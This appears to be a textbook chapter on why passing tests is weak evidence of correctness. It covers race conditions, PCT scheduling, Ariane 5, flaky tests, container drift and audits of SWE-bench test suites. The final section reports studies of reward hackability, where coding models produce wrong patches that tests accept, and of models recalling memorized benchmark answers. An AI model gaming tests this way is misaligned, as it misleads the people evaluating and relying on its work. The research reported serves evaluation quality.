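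GE's Mike Unum told The Register that XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing, and he doubted that more testing would have revealed it. By the rule of three, that record suggests with 95 percent confidence that the fault occurs at most once in a million hours. But more than 100 utilities used XA/21, and if each ran one copy around the clock, they would total nearly 900,000 hours a year. A fault at that rate would occur at one of them almost every year. FirstEnergy told investigators that its alarm software had failed before, though not in this way.

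GE Energy (2004) objected to accounts that blamed its software for the blackout. The official report lists other causes, including untrimmed trees and inadequate operator training. But NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, concluded in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the computer and alarm failures contributed directly to the operators' lack of awareness.

### How an update gets lost

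A *thread* is a sequence of steps that a program carries out alongside other threads, using the same memory. XA/21's processes were separate programs, but they shared a data structure, so the same problem could arise. This function counts alarms:

```python
def record_alarm():
    global count
    n = count
    count = n + 1
```

Suppose `count` is 0 and two threads each record one alarm:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | `count` afterwards |
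|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | writes 1 | | 1 |
| 4 | | writes 1 | 1 |

Two alarms arrived, but the count is 1 because thread B overwrote thread A's update. An *interleaving* is one order in which the steps of several threads can run. Six are possible here, and four of them lose an update. The count is right only in the other two, where one thread finishes both steps before the other begins. A single-threaded test runs every line of the function and always passes.

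The usual repair is a *lock*, which only one thread can hold at a time:

```python
    with lock:
        n = count
        count = n + 1
```

If thread B reaches the lock while thread A holds it, thread B waits. Only the two correct orders remain.

### What data-race detectors check

The version without a lock contains a *data race*. Pratikakis, Foster and Hicks define this in *LOCKSMITH* as two threads accessing the same memory location without synchronization, at least one of them writing. Their tool analyzes a program without running it and checks whether the program always holds the same lock when it accesses a given shared location. A program that follows this rule has no data races.

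It can still lose updates, as this version does:

```python
    with lock:
        n = count
    with lock:
        count = n + 1
```

Every access to `count` now holds the lock, so there is no data race. But thread A releases the lock between reading and writing, and thread B can read the old value in the gap. Some data races are also harmless, such as when one thread waits in a loop until another sets a flag. A race detector used to judge whether a program is thread-safe can therefore pass an unsafe program or reject a safe one, even if it finds every data race correctly.

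Other detectors watch memory accesses while the program runs. According to *Race Directed Random Testing of Concurrent Programs* (2008), this can change the timing enough to hide a race. The paper instead combines race detection with a scheduler that picks the next thread at random, to find out whether a suspected race is real and whether it causes an error.

### Counting the interleavings

Trying every order is practical only for very small programs. If two threads take 10 steps each, an order is fixed by choosing which 10 of the 20 positions belong to the first thread. The number of choices is

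20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

For three threads of 10 steps, it is

30! / (10! × 10! × 10!) ≈ 5.6 × 10^12.

At a million orders per second, the first set would take a fifth of a second and the second about 64 days. Two threads of 100 steps each have about 9 × 10^58 orders. All these figures are for a single input.

### Why repeating a test hardly helps

Programmers often look for race conditions by *stress testing*, running the same test many times under heavy load. But the operating system determines the order of the steps, and the order tends to be similar each time. Four of the six possible orders in `record_alarm` lose an update, but these will probably occur in fewer than four out of six runs, because a thread usually finishes both steps without interruption.

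Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, ran six programs with known bugs a million times each under heavy load. Three of the bugs never appeared. In one of these programs, they tracked 168 pairs of events that could happen in a particular order. Stress testing covered no more than 20 percent of the pairs and found no new ones after 8,192 runs. After a million passing runs, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the orders of events that this machine produces under this load.

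Choosing the next thread by flipping a coin at every step doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a bug appears only if one thread takes 30 steps before the other takes its first. The bug requires only that one event come before another, but to trigger it the coin would have to land the same way 30 times in a row, which happens about once in a billion runs.

### A scheduler with a guarantee

Burckhardt and colleagues define a bug's *depth*, d, as the smallest number of such ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. A bug has depth 1 if it occurs whenever one thread uses an object before another creates it. The lost update has depth 2, because each of the two threads must read before the other writes.

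Their method, probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), makes only a few random choices per run:

1. It gives each thread a random priority.
2. It picks d − 1 random steps of the run as change points.
3. It always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. When a thread reaches a change point, its priority drops below all the starting priorities.

For a program with at most n threads and k steps in total, each run finds a bug of depth d with a probability of at least

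1 / (n × k^(d − 1)).

A bug of depth 1 appears if the thread that needs to run late gets the lowest priority, which has a probability of 1/n. Each further constraint may require a change point at exactly the right step, which has a probability of 1/k.

For two calls to `record_alarm`, n is 2, k is 4 and d is 2, so the guarantee is 1/8. The actual probability is 1/4, because the update is lost whenever the change point interrupts whichever thread goes first between its two steps.

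One of the six programs is a work-stealing queue, a list of tasks from which idle threads take work. It has two threads, 1,488 synchronization operations (such as taking a lock) and a bug of depth 2. PCT needs to count only these operations as steps, so the guarantee is

1 / (2 × 1,488) = 1/2,976 per run.

By the rule of three, the probability of missing the bug falls to 5 percent after about 8,900 independent runs (3 × 2,976). If the bug had depth 3, the guaranteed chance of finding it in a single run would be 1 in 4.4 million, and the same confidence would take about 13 million runs.

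In practice the bug appeared in 0.2 percent of runs, so about 1,500 would be enough. The difference was greater for some of the other programs:

| Program | Stress testing | Random pauses | PCT, measured | PCT, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| LU | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Barnes | 0.74% | 1.01% | 49.16% | 50% |
| Pbzip2 | 0 | 0 | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
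| Dryad | 0 | 0 | 16.4% | 0.002% |

PCT often does better than its guarantee because there may be several ways to trigger the same bug in a program. On Barnes, it did slightly worse than the guarantee because the working version of PCT sometimes adjusts priorities to keep a thread from waiting forever.

The guarantee makes a series of passing runs stronger evidence than ordinary passing tests. After 8,900 clean runs of the queue, a tester can exclude any bug of depth 1 or 2 with 95 percent confidence, however rarely it would appear in normal use. But this holds only for the input tested, and only if a crash or an assertion would reveal the bug.

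### Why two threads are harder to analyze than one

The proofs in the earlier section on the halting problem relied on unlimited memory for data. In programs with threads, undecidability arises even if every variable can only be true or false, provided that procedures can call themselves to any depth. Ramalingam (2000) proved in *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* that no analysis of such programs can keep exact track of both procedure calls and synchronization, even for the simplest questions.

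If such a program has a single thread, algorithms can decide whether it ever violates an assertion. The program keeps its unfinished procedure calls on a stack, and the algorithms can handle a stack of unlimited size because the program can add or remove only the top item. Two threads have two stacks, which together can imitate the tape of a Turing machine. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the machine's position, and the other holds those to the right. Whenever the machine moves, a symbol passes from one stack to the other, so the program has to switch threads.

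The imitation fails if the number of switches is limited. Qadeer and Rehof proved in *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software* (2005) that the problem is then decidable, even if the program keeps creating new threads. They divide a run into *contexts*, stretches in which a single thread runs without interruption. Their algorithm determines whether a program can violate an assertion in a run of at most k contexts, or k − 1 switches. Unlike bounded model checking, it doesn't limit how often each loop repeats, so a thread can run for any length of time between switches.

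The time required grows exponentially with k. Each additional context multiplies the upper bound on running time by roughly the number of threads times the number of possible combinations of shared-variable values. The method also misses any bug that needs more switches than k allows.

Still, a low limit on switches between threads rules out most of the orders. Of the 184,756 interleavings of two 10-step threads, only 830 have four switches or fewer. For two 100-step threads, fewer than a million of the 9 × 10^58 interleavings do. Qadeer and Rehof describe a bug in a transaction manager that needs exactly four switches. One thread checks that a link in a list isn't empty, the other thread empties it, and the first thread then follows the link and crashes. An earlier tool that allowed only two switches could not have found the bug.

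### How many threads real bugs need

Limited searches are useful only if real bugs need few threads and few ordering constraints, and most known bugs do. Lu, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Learning from Mistakes*, examined 105 concurrency bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Enforcing a certain order between two threads was enough to trigger 96 percent of them. For 92 percent, it was enough to enforce a certain order among no more than four memory accesses.

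However, Lu and colleagues chose bugs that programmers had already explained clearly. Bugs that need five threads and ten accesses are harder to trigger and explain, so they may be more common than the sample suggests. About a third of the bugs that weren't deadlocks (threads waiting for each other forever) involved more than one variable, and many detectors at the time did not handle such bugs well.

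*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in operating system code. Of the 200 bugs it analyzed, 98.5 percent could be triggered with one or two threads. But 27.5 percent appeared only after a particular *interrupt*, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work and run other code. A tool that controls only the order of threads would miss these. Hardware is another obstacle, because 45 percent of the bugs could not appear in the virtual machines typically used by Syzbot, the leading automatic testing service for Linux.

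These bugs remained in Linux for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 for kernel bugs in general. Gong and colleagues could determine how 85 of them were found, and automatic tools found only about a third of those.

### Recent testing tools and language models

Methods like PCT have been slow to reach ordinary software projects. *Fray* (2025) reports that large Java projects still run stress tests in a loop, partly because controlling the order of threads in Java is difficult. The paper presents a tool that controls this order in existing programs. In mature projects, the tool found 18 bugs that can make 371 of the projects' own tests fail, but only under particular interleavings.

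A language model can help choose the order in which threads run. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent reads the code and the records of real runs, then proposes a possible bug. The agent turns the proposal into a short plan that specifies the order in which events must happen and the values certain variables must have. A scheduler runs the program, following the plan where it applies and making the remaining choices at random.

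One of their examples comes from SpiderMonkey, the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. SpiderMonkey keeps a list of blocks of compiled code and a flag that shows whether the list contains anything. Suppose thread A removes the last block but pauses before setting the flag to false. Thread B adds a new block and sets the flag to true. Thread A then continues and sets the flag to false, although the list is no longer empty. The next time thread B tries to use memory outside the permitted range, SpiderMonkey skips a safety check because the flag is false, and the program crashes. A lock protects the list, and the flag is a type of variable that threads can safely share, so a data-race detector would not report either.

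Zhang and colleagues don't accept the agent's claims as evidence. They note that language models often make mistakes about how threads interact, and sometimes refer to variables or lines of code that don't exist. The system therefore checks each plan against the program before running it. If the predicted failure occurs, the system records the order in which the threads ran so that anyone can replay the failure. This recording refutes the claim that the program is thread-safe. If no failure occurs, the system reports whether the threads ran in the planned order.

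On RaceBench, a collection of programs with known bugs, REINS found 38 more bugs than the best existing method in the same time. It also found six new bugs in two real projects, and developers have confirmed three of them. REINS detects only visible failures, such as crashes, failed assertions and hangs, so it would miss the lost update in `record_alarm` unless someone added an assertion that compares `count` with the number of alarms.

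These results show that language models can help to refute claims of thread safety, but not that they can confirm them. REINS marks a suspected bug as "uncertain" if it can neither trigger it nor rule it out, and it may miss other bugs entirely. If a model explains that `record_alarm` is thread-safe because threads always hold the lock when they access `count`, a static tool can often check that reason. But the reason can be true and the conclusion still false, as in the version with two separate locked steps.

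## Does it behave the same elsewhere? Ariane 5 and unstable tests

A program's behavior can depend on things its text doesn't settle, such as the order in which threads run, the processor, the library versions, the clock and the network. A change in any of these can make working code fail. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight because of software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

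### A number that fitted on Ariane 4

Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, which had its own computer. It carried two such systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, particularly the software, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

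Part of this software aligned the unit before launch. It calculated a value called BH (horizontal bias), which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence BH exceeded that range.

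Java's integer addition wraps around silently, but this conversion raised an error. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit failed one 72-millisecond cycle later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swiveled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

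By then the alignment calculation no longer served any purpose. On Ariane 4, it continued after lift-off so that the launch team could restart quickly if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need this feature.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left BH and two others unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked that belief against trajectory data.

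In practice, this claim had held:

> On Ariane 4 flights, BH fits in 16 bits for as long as the alignment calculation runs.

The launch depended on a different claim:

> On Ariane 5 flights, BH fits in 16 bits for as long as the alignment calculation runs.

The code was the same on both rockets, but no amount of successful use on Ariane 4 could establish that it would work on Ariane 5. The standby unit did not help, because it ran the same software on nearly the same measurements.

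The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the complete flight used other software in place of the real units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. It also criticized the lack of stated limits on where the unit could be used. A proof that the conversion never overflows would have had to assume a limit on BH, which an engineer could then have compared with the new trajectory.

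### The environment is part of the claim

A claim about what a program does holds relative to an *environment*, which includes the hardware, compiler, library versions, clock, regional settings, network and file system. For a rocket's software, it also includes the trajectory. The full claim is therefore "in environment E, the program does this for every permitted input". People usually leave out E, so a reader may take the claim to cover every computer that might run the program.

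This Python function returns the date of an event. It receives the time as a number of seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC):

```python
from datetime import datetime

def day_of(seconds):
    return str(datetime.fromtimestamp(seconds).date())
```

`day_of(0)` returns 1970-01-01 on a computer set to Paris time and 1969-12-31 on one set to New York time, because at time 0 it was still seven in the evening in New York. A test that expects 1970-01-01 passes on the first computer and fails on the second, although the code and the input are the same.

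The programmer can remove this dependence by passing a time zone to `fromtimestamp`. The time zone then becomes part of the code or an explicit input, which testers can see and vary. Dependence on the language itself is harder to remove. For example, `round(2.5)` returns 3.0 in Python 2 and 2 in Python 3, which rounds ties to the nearest even number.

### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

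If the environment changes from one run to the next, so can the verdict. Here is a test of `day_of` that compares it with the computer's calendar:

```python
assert day_of(time.time()) == str(date.today())
```

The test reads the clock twice. It nearly always passes, but it fails if midnight falls between the two readings. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail on the same code.

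Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5 percent of test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and almost 16 percent of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84 percent of transitions from passing to failing involved a flaky test. This share can be high despite the low rate per run because most changes to a program don't break most of its tests, so real new failures are rare too.

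Small failure rates also add up across many tests. An average Google project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release. If each failed independently in 1.5 percent of runs, an average of 15 would fail per run, and all 1,000 would pass in only about one run in 3.7 million. But flaky failures often aren't independent. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry and Kapfhammer, 2025) found that 75 percent of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tend to fail together, mainly because of network problems and unstable external dependencies. Fixing a shared cause may therefore repair a whole cluster.

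The causes depend on the kind of software and test. In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) used language models to classify 559 reports of flaky tests that developers had fixed in the SAP HANA database. Concurrency, which includes the race conditions described earlier, accounted for 23 percent and timeouts for 16 percent. Configuration accounted for 10 percent, as did tests that wrongly assumed a fixed order of results or an exact error message. Differences between platforms caused 7 percent. In another 6 percent, the test failed because the program itself was faulty.

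Only three of these reports concerned the network. But in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026), a study of 86 flaky tests of complete web applications, the most common known cause (27 percent) was trouble with the network or outside services. The test code and the log were enough to identify a cause for only 42 percent of the tests.

The usual remedy is to run a failed test again. Google's developers could mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. This reduces false rejections but can cause false acceptances. If a real race condition makes a test fail in 10 percent of runs, three failures in a row happen only once in a thousand attempts. Micco similarly warns that Google's tool for taking very flaky tests out of use could easily hide a race condition.

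### What containers keep fixed

Many causes of instability disappear if every run starts from the same files. A *container* runs a program in isolation, with its own libraries and system files, which come from a saved snapshot called an *image*. Docker, the most popular container software, builds images from a short recipe such as this:

```
FROM python:3.13-slim
RUN pip install pandas
```

Everyone who runs the same saved image gets the same version of the data library pandas. Rebuilding the image from the recipe may give a different version, because the second line installs whichever one is current that day. Writing `pandas==2.2.3` *pins* the version of pandas, but not the versions of other libraries installed with it, such as NumPy.

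In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) retried 5,298 recipes that had built successfully less than two years earlier, in 2023. Only 72 percent still built. The researchers could compare installed packages with those in the original for 1,096 images, and just 70 had the same version of every package. Saving the images avoids this problem only as long as somebody keeps them. The researchers could still download 1,541 of the 3,620 original images whose addresses they knew.

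A stricter standard is that rebuilding produces exactly the same bits. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 software projects with Docker recipes. Only 56 percent produced an image, and 2.7 percent of those produced identical bits when rebuilt without special settings. A program can fail this standard and still behave the same, since a different timestamp in a file is enough to change the bits.

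Even a saved container image doesn't capture the whole environment. Containers share the core of the host computer's operating system, and the clock, processor, memory limits and network also come from outside the image.

### Unstable verdicts on coding models

Developers usually test and train coding models in containers, so these outside conditions can affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped any container that exceeded its recommended memory, even briefly, and the infrastructure error rate was 5.8 percent. Without limits, the error rate was 0.5 percent and the model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting.

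Fewer crashes explain only part of this gain. Up to about three times the recommended resources, most of the runs that no longer crashed still failed. Beyond that, the model could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries, to solve tasks it couldn't solve before. On SWE-bench, where models fix reported bugs in real software projects, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

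Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, including eight hours for every task. They also fixed 19 tasks that were flaky or poorly specified. The benchmark's version numbers now show which old results remain valid. A change in the first digit means models must attempt the tasks again, while a change in the second means only the grading must be repeated.

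The tasks used for training have similar problems. TMax is a collection of about 14,600 command-line tasks, each with its own container. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) found 6.9 percent of the tasks invalid, including 5.9 percent that failed a test of their own starting state. *Scaling Agentic RL*, by the infrastructure company Prime Intellect, reports that all the containers started and set up correctly. The two results are compatible, because a container can start without errors and still lack a file that the task needs.

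Prime Intellect also checked several collections of bug-fixing tasks by applying the reference fix, which should make the tests pass. It dropped 56 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym, mostly because their tests depended on the network or on timing. It dropped 15 percent of Scale-SWE and 53 percent of Multi-SWE, but some of those tasks had other defects, such as counting as solved before anyone had changed the code.

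Faults also occur during training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists unstable feedback from the environment among the difficulties of training on long tasks. The developers of this coding model improved the reliability of the isolated environments it works in, so that fewer environment errors would corrupt the reward. A model that writes a correct program may get no reward if the environment fails. How much this harms training depends on whether the errors are random.

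Benchmark developers try to remove flaky tasks by repeating the tests. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) ran the tests on the reference solution three times and kept only tasks with identical results. *BeyondSWE* (2026) ran them five times. This catches very unstable tests but misses many others. A test that fails in 10 percent of runs has a 59 percent chance of passing five times in a row, and it takes 29 runs to catch it with 95 percent probability.

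### Repeatable in one environment

A verdict that stays the same across repeated runs in one environment may still change in another. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluations behind 1,929 recorded verdicts on programs by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. They ran each evaluation six times, three of them with very little processor time. Only two verdicts varied between runs under the same conditions, but 23 (1.19 percent) differed from the original record in all six runs.

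Nine of the 23 came from tests that fetch a web page, which the new containers couldn't do because they had no network access. Seven came from a change in the list of required tests. The other seven had no known cause and disappeared on a second computer. When the researchers used newly rebuilt images, 16 verdicts changed. The same version of the agent still came out best, because it had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, but the changes could have altered the result if the scores had been closer.

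A fixed environment can also favor one correct solution over another. Ding and colleagues tested containers that had no network access and held only the libraries needed by the reference fix. They chose 11 tasks in which that fix changes a library version. The reference fix passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 other patches failed, although the benchmark had accepted all 15. On one task, patches from three models needed a library version that wasn't in the container. All six patches passed once the researchers supplied the missing libraries. Checking a container with the reference fix alone can therefore miss such false rejections. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these results don't measure how common the problem is.

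Pinning has a drawback for users too, because a pinned library no longer receives security updates automatically. If users install newer versions while the tests still run with the old ones, passing tests provide little evidence about how the program behaves for those users.

Testing every combination of versions soon becomes impractical. Three operating systems, five versions of Python and four versions of each of three libraries make 3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 960 environments. Changing one setting at a time takes far fewer runs and can still refute a claim. For example, the test that `day_of(0)` returns 1970-01-01 passes every time in a container set to UTC, but fails on the first run with the time zone set to New York.

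## Does the patch fix the bug? Test suites that judge AI-written code

When a language model proposes a fix for a bug, the fix usually counts as correct if it passes a test suite. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, works this way, as do many task sets used to train coding models. Researchers who audited these tests found that they accept many wrong fixes and reject many correct ones.

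### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone had reported a bug or requested a change in a post called an *issue*, and a programmer had responded with a *pull request*, which contained a fix and tests for it. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. It doesn't see the tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the benchmark then applies the patch and runs two kinds of tests:

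- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the original code and pass with the programmer's own fix, the *reference patch*. Their purpose is to show that the model has resolved the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both with and without the reference patch. Their purpose is to show that the model hasn't broken anything else.

The model's patch counts as correct only if all of these tests pass.

Before adding a bug-fixing task to a collection, developers check only that the original code fails the tests and the reference patch passes them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows only that a patch can pass, not that every correct patch passes or that only correct patches do.

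### A wrong patch that passed

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as soon as it creates them, but users can switch this off. The issue reported that SymPy then refused to create the point (1, 2), complaining of imaginary coordinates. The error came from this check:

```python
for a in coords:
    if a.is_number and im(a):
        raise ValueError('imaginary coordinate')
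```

`im(a)` is the imaginary part of `a`. For a real number it is normally 0, which Python treats as false. With simplification off, `im(1)` stays an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejects points with real coordinates too.

The reference patch replaces `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, which is true only if the imaginary part really isn't zero. The coding agent CodeStory instead put the whole check under `if evaluate:`, so SymPy skips it whenever simplification is off. The two patches behave differently for a point with an imaginary coordinate:

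| Point, simplification off | Original code | Reference patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Error | Created | Created |
| (i, 1) | Error | Error | Created |

CodeStory's patch resolves the issue but makes SymPy accept an invalid point when simplification is off. SWE-bench counted the patch as correct because none of the tests it ran covered that case. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the fault with a tool that prompts a language model to write tests on which CodeStory's patch and the developers' patch give different results.

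### How many passing patches are wrong

Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches that three coding agents wrote for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had screened for quality. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all the test files in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8 percent) failed at least one test that the reference patch passes. They had excluded flaky tests and tests of code formatting.

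Their tool also found that 29.6 percent of passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong. With two thirds of the sample undecided, the true share could be much higher.

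In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of gap in the tests. In a *coverage gap*, the tests don't execute some of the code that the patch affects. In a *semantic blind spot*, the tests execute the code but don't check all the behavior that matters. For example, one task was to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the reference patch converts it. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail if the password is a number.

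To close these gaps, the researchers had a language model write new tests in two stages. In the first, the model wrote tests from the issue and the reference patch, then added more for affected lines that no test had executed. In the second, it wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, then wrote tests to reject those that still passed. This resembles mutation testing, but uses realistic mistakes instead of small mechanical changes.

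The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place. Across the 30 agents, the initial model-written tests lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points. Adding tests for previously unexecuted lines increased the average drop only to 11.3 points, so here too, executing more code exposed few additional faults. Adding the tests against wrong patches brought the drop to 14.6 points.

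Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that wrongly depended on details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Without those 53 tasks, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15 percent.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, counted the tasks on which a model could produce a wrong patch that passes the tests. The first version reported 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.6 percent). A later version corrected this to 11 tasks (22.4 percent), because on three of the 14 the only passing patches were equivalent to the reference fix.

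The rate also depends on the model that writes the patches. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model that could see part of the reference patch, succeeded on 28 of the 49 tasks in one run. A stricter count of the original audit, limited to patches that a human reader judged wrong, gives 8 tasks. All the tasks came from two of the 12 projects, so none of these figures is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

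### Correct patches that fail

A bug often has several correct fixes, and a test written for one may reject the others. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, some of them by changing a different part of the program.

In 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's developers had 93 programmers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. One task concerns a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires a warning that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the project's programmers chose. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the model doesn't have access to the discussion where the project's programmers agreed on the wording.

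Three reviewers checked each task, and a serious objection from any one was enough to flag it, so the share of flagged tasks may be too high. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained, but the screening still missed many faulty tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4 percent of them, reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description:

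- In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of a particular implementation. For one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A patch without a function of that name fails before the tests even begin.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked features that the description didn't ask for. For example, one pull request resolved three issues, but the model received only one of them.
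- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to these difficult tasks and amounts to 82 of them, or 16.4 percent of all 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

OpenAI's other reason was that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their reference patches from memory. On one Django task, the tests need a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1. Tests that require a name missing from the issue can reward a model for remembering the project's history.

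OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 tasks are broken, mainly because their tests are too strict or check too little, or because their instructions are incomplete or misleading. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revision of the benchmark that changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. A more extensive revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 tasks, leaving 642. Rajan could still get a wrong patch accepted on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from this version.

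Most of these audits rely on reviewers' opinions. Zhang and colleagues added a direct check in their audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Two language models examined each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. If either suspected that an assertion was too strict, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed in the suspicious detail. The researchers counted an error only if such a fix failed the tests, which happened on 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55 percent).

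The models judged whether the alternative fix was reasonable, but another experiment supports the results. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the issue for some tasks, a small model that had attempted each task eight times succeeded 2.1 more times on average. On one task, a single added sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. The tests may therefore be at fault when a model never solves a task. In one sample, 74 percent of the tasks that the small model never solved had a test that rejected a correct fix, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved.

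### Why the measured rates differ

Zhang and colleagues also measured false acceptance, and counted 26.1 percent of 1,854 different passing patches from the small model as wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behavior that the reference patch did not. Two of the researchers separately reviewed 15 of the flagged patches and considered 10 and 12 of them wrong, so the rule makes some mistakes. It also misses patches that only partly fix the bug.

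Other studies report much lower rates. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) estimates that 1.85 percent of the patches that pass its tests are wrong. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches by leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, and confirmed that 12 were wrong.

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches that fail the project's other tests | 7.8% of 877 |
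| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches that fail new tests | 19.8% of 11,041 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Passing patches shown to break existing behavior | 26.1% of 1,854 |
| Rajan | Tasks on which a model got a wrong patch accepted | 22.4% of 49 |
| Rajan | Passing DeepSWE patches confirmed wrong | 0.9% of 1,344 |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | Passing patches estimated to be wrong | 1.85% |

Wu and colleagues decline to combine such rates into one, because the studies use different samples and definitions. For example, counting tasks with at least one wrong patch gives a higher rate than counting wrong patches if those patches are spread across many tasks. In the SWE-Gym audit, 26.1 percent of passing patches were wrong, but 52 percent of the tasks with a passing patch (224 of 432) had at least one that was wrong.

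The rate also depends on how hard researchers look for errors. Of the same 11,041 patches for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS rejected 2,184, while UTBoost, an earlier project that also added model-written tests to the benchmark, rejected 105. To confirm an error on DeepSWE, Rajan required a demonstrated difference on a stated requirement and the agreement of three model reviews. Another method, TestJack, refuted 43.5 percent of passing attempts on the same benchmark, with different models and a different rule for confirming errors.

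How well tests judge a patch also depends on the type of task. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* starts with a working program, has a model insert a bug, and keeps the bug only if the tests catch it. The model being tested then only has to restore behavior that the program already had. Many of the programs also solve short, self-contained problems. A SWE-bench patch, by contrast, may have to add new behavior to a large project, and it can affect code that the task's tests don't cover.

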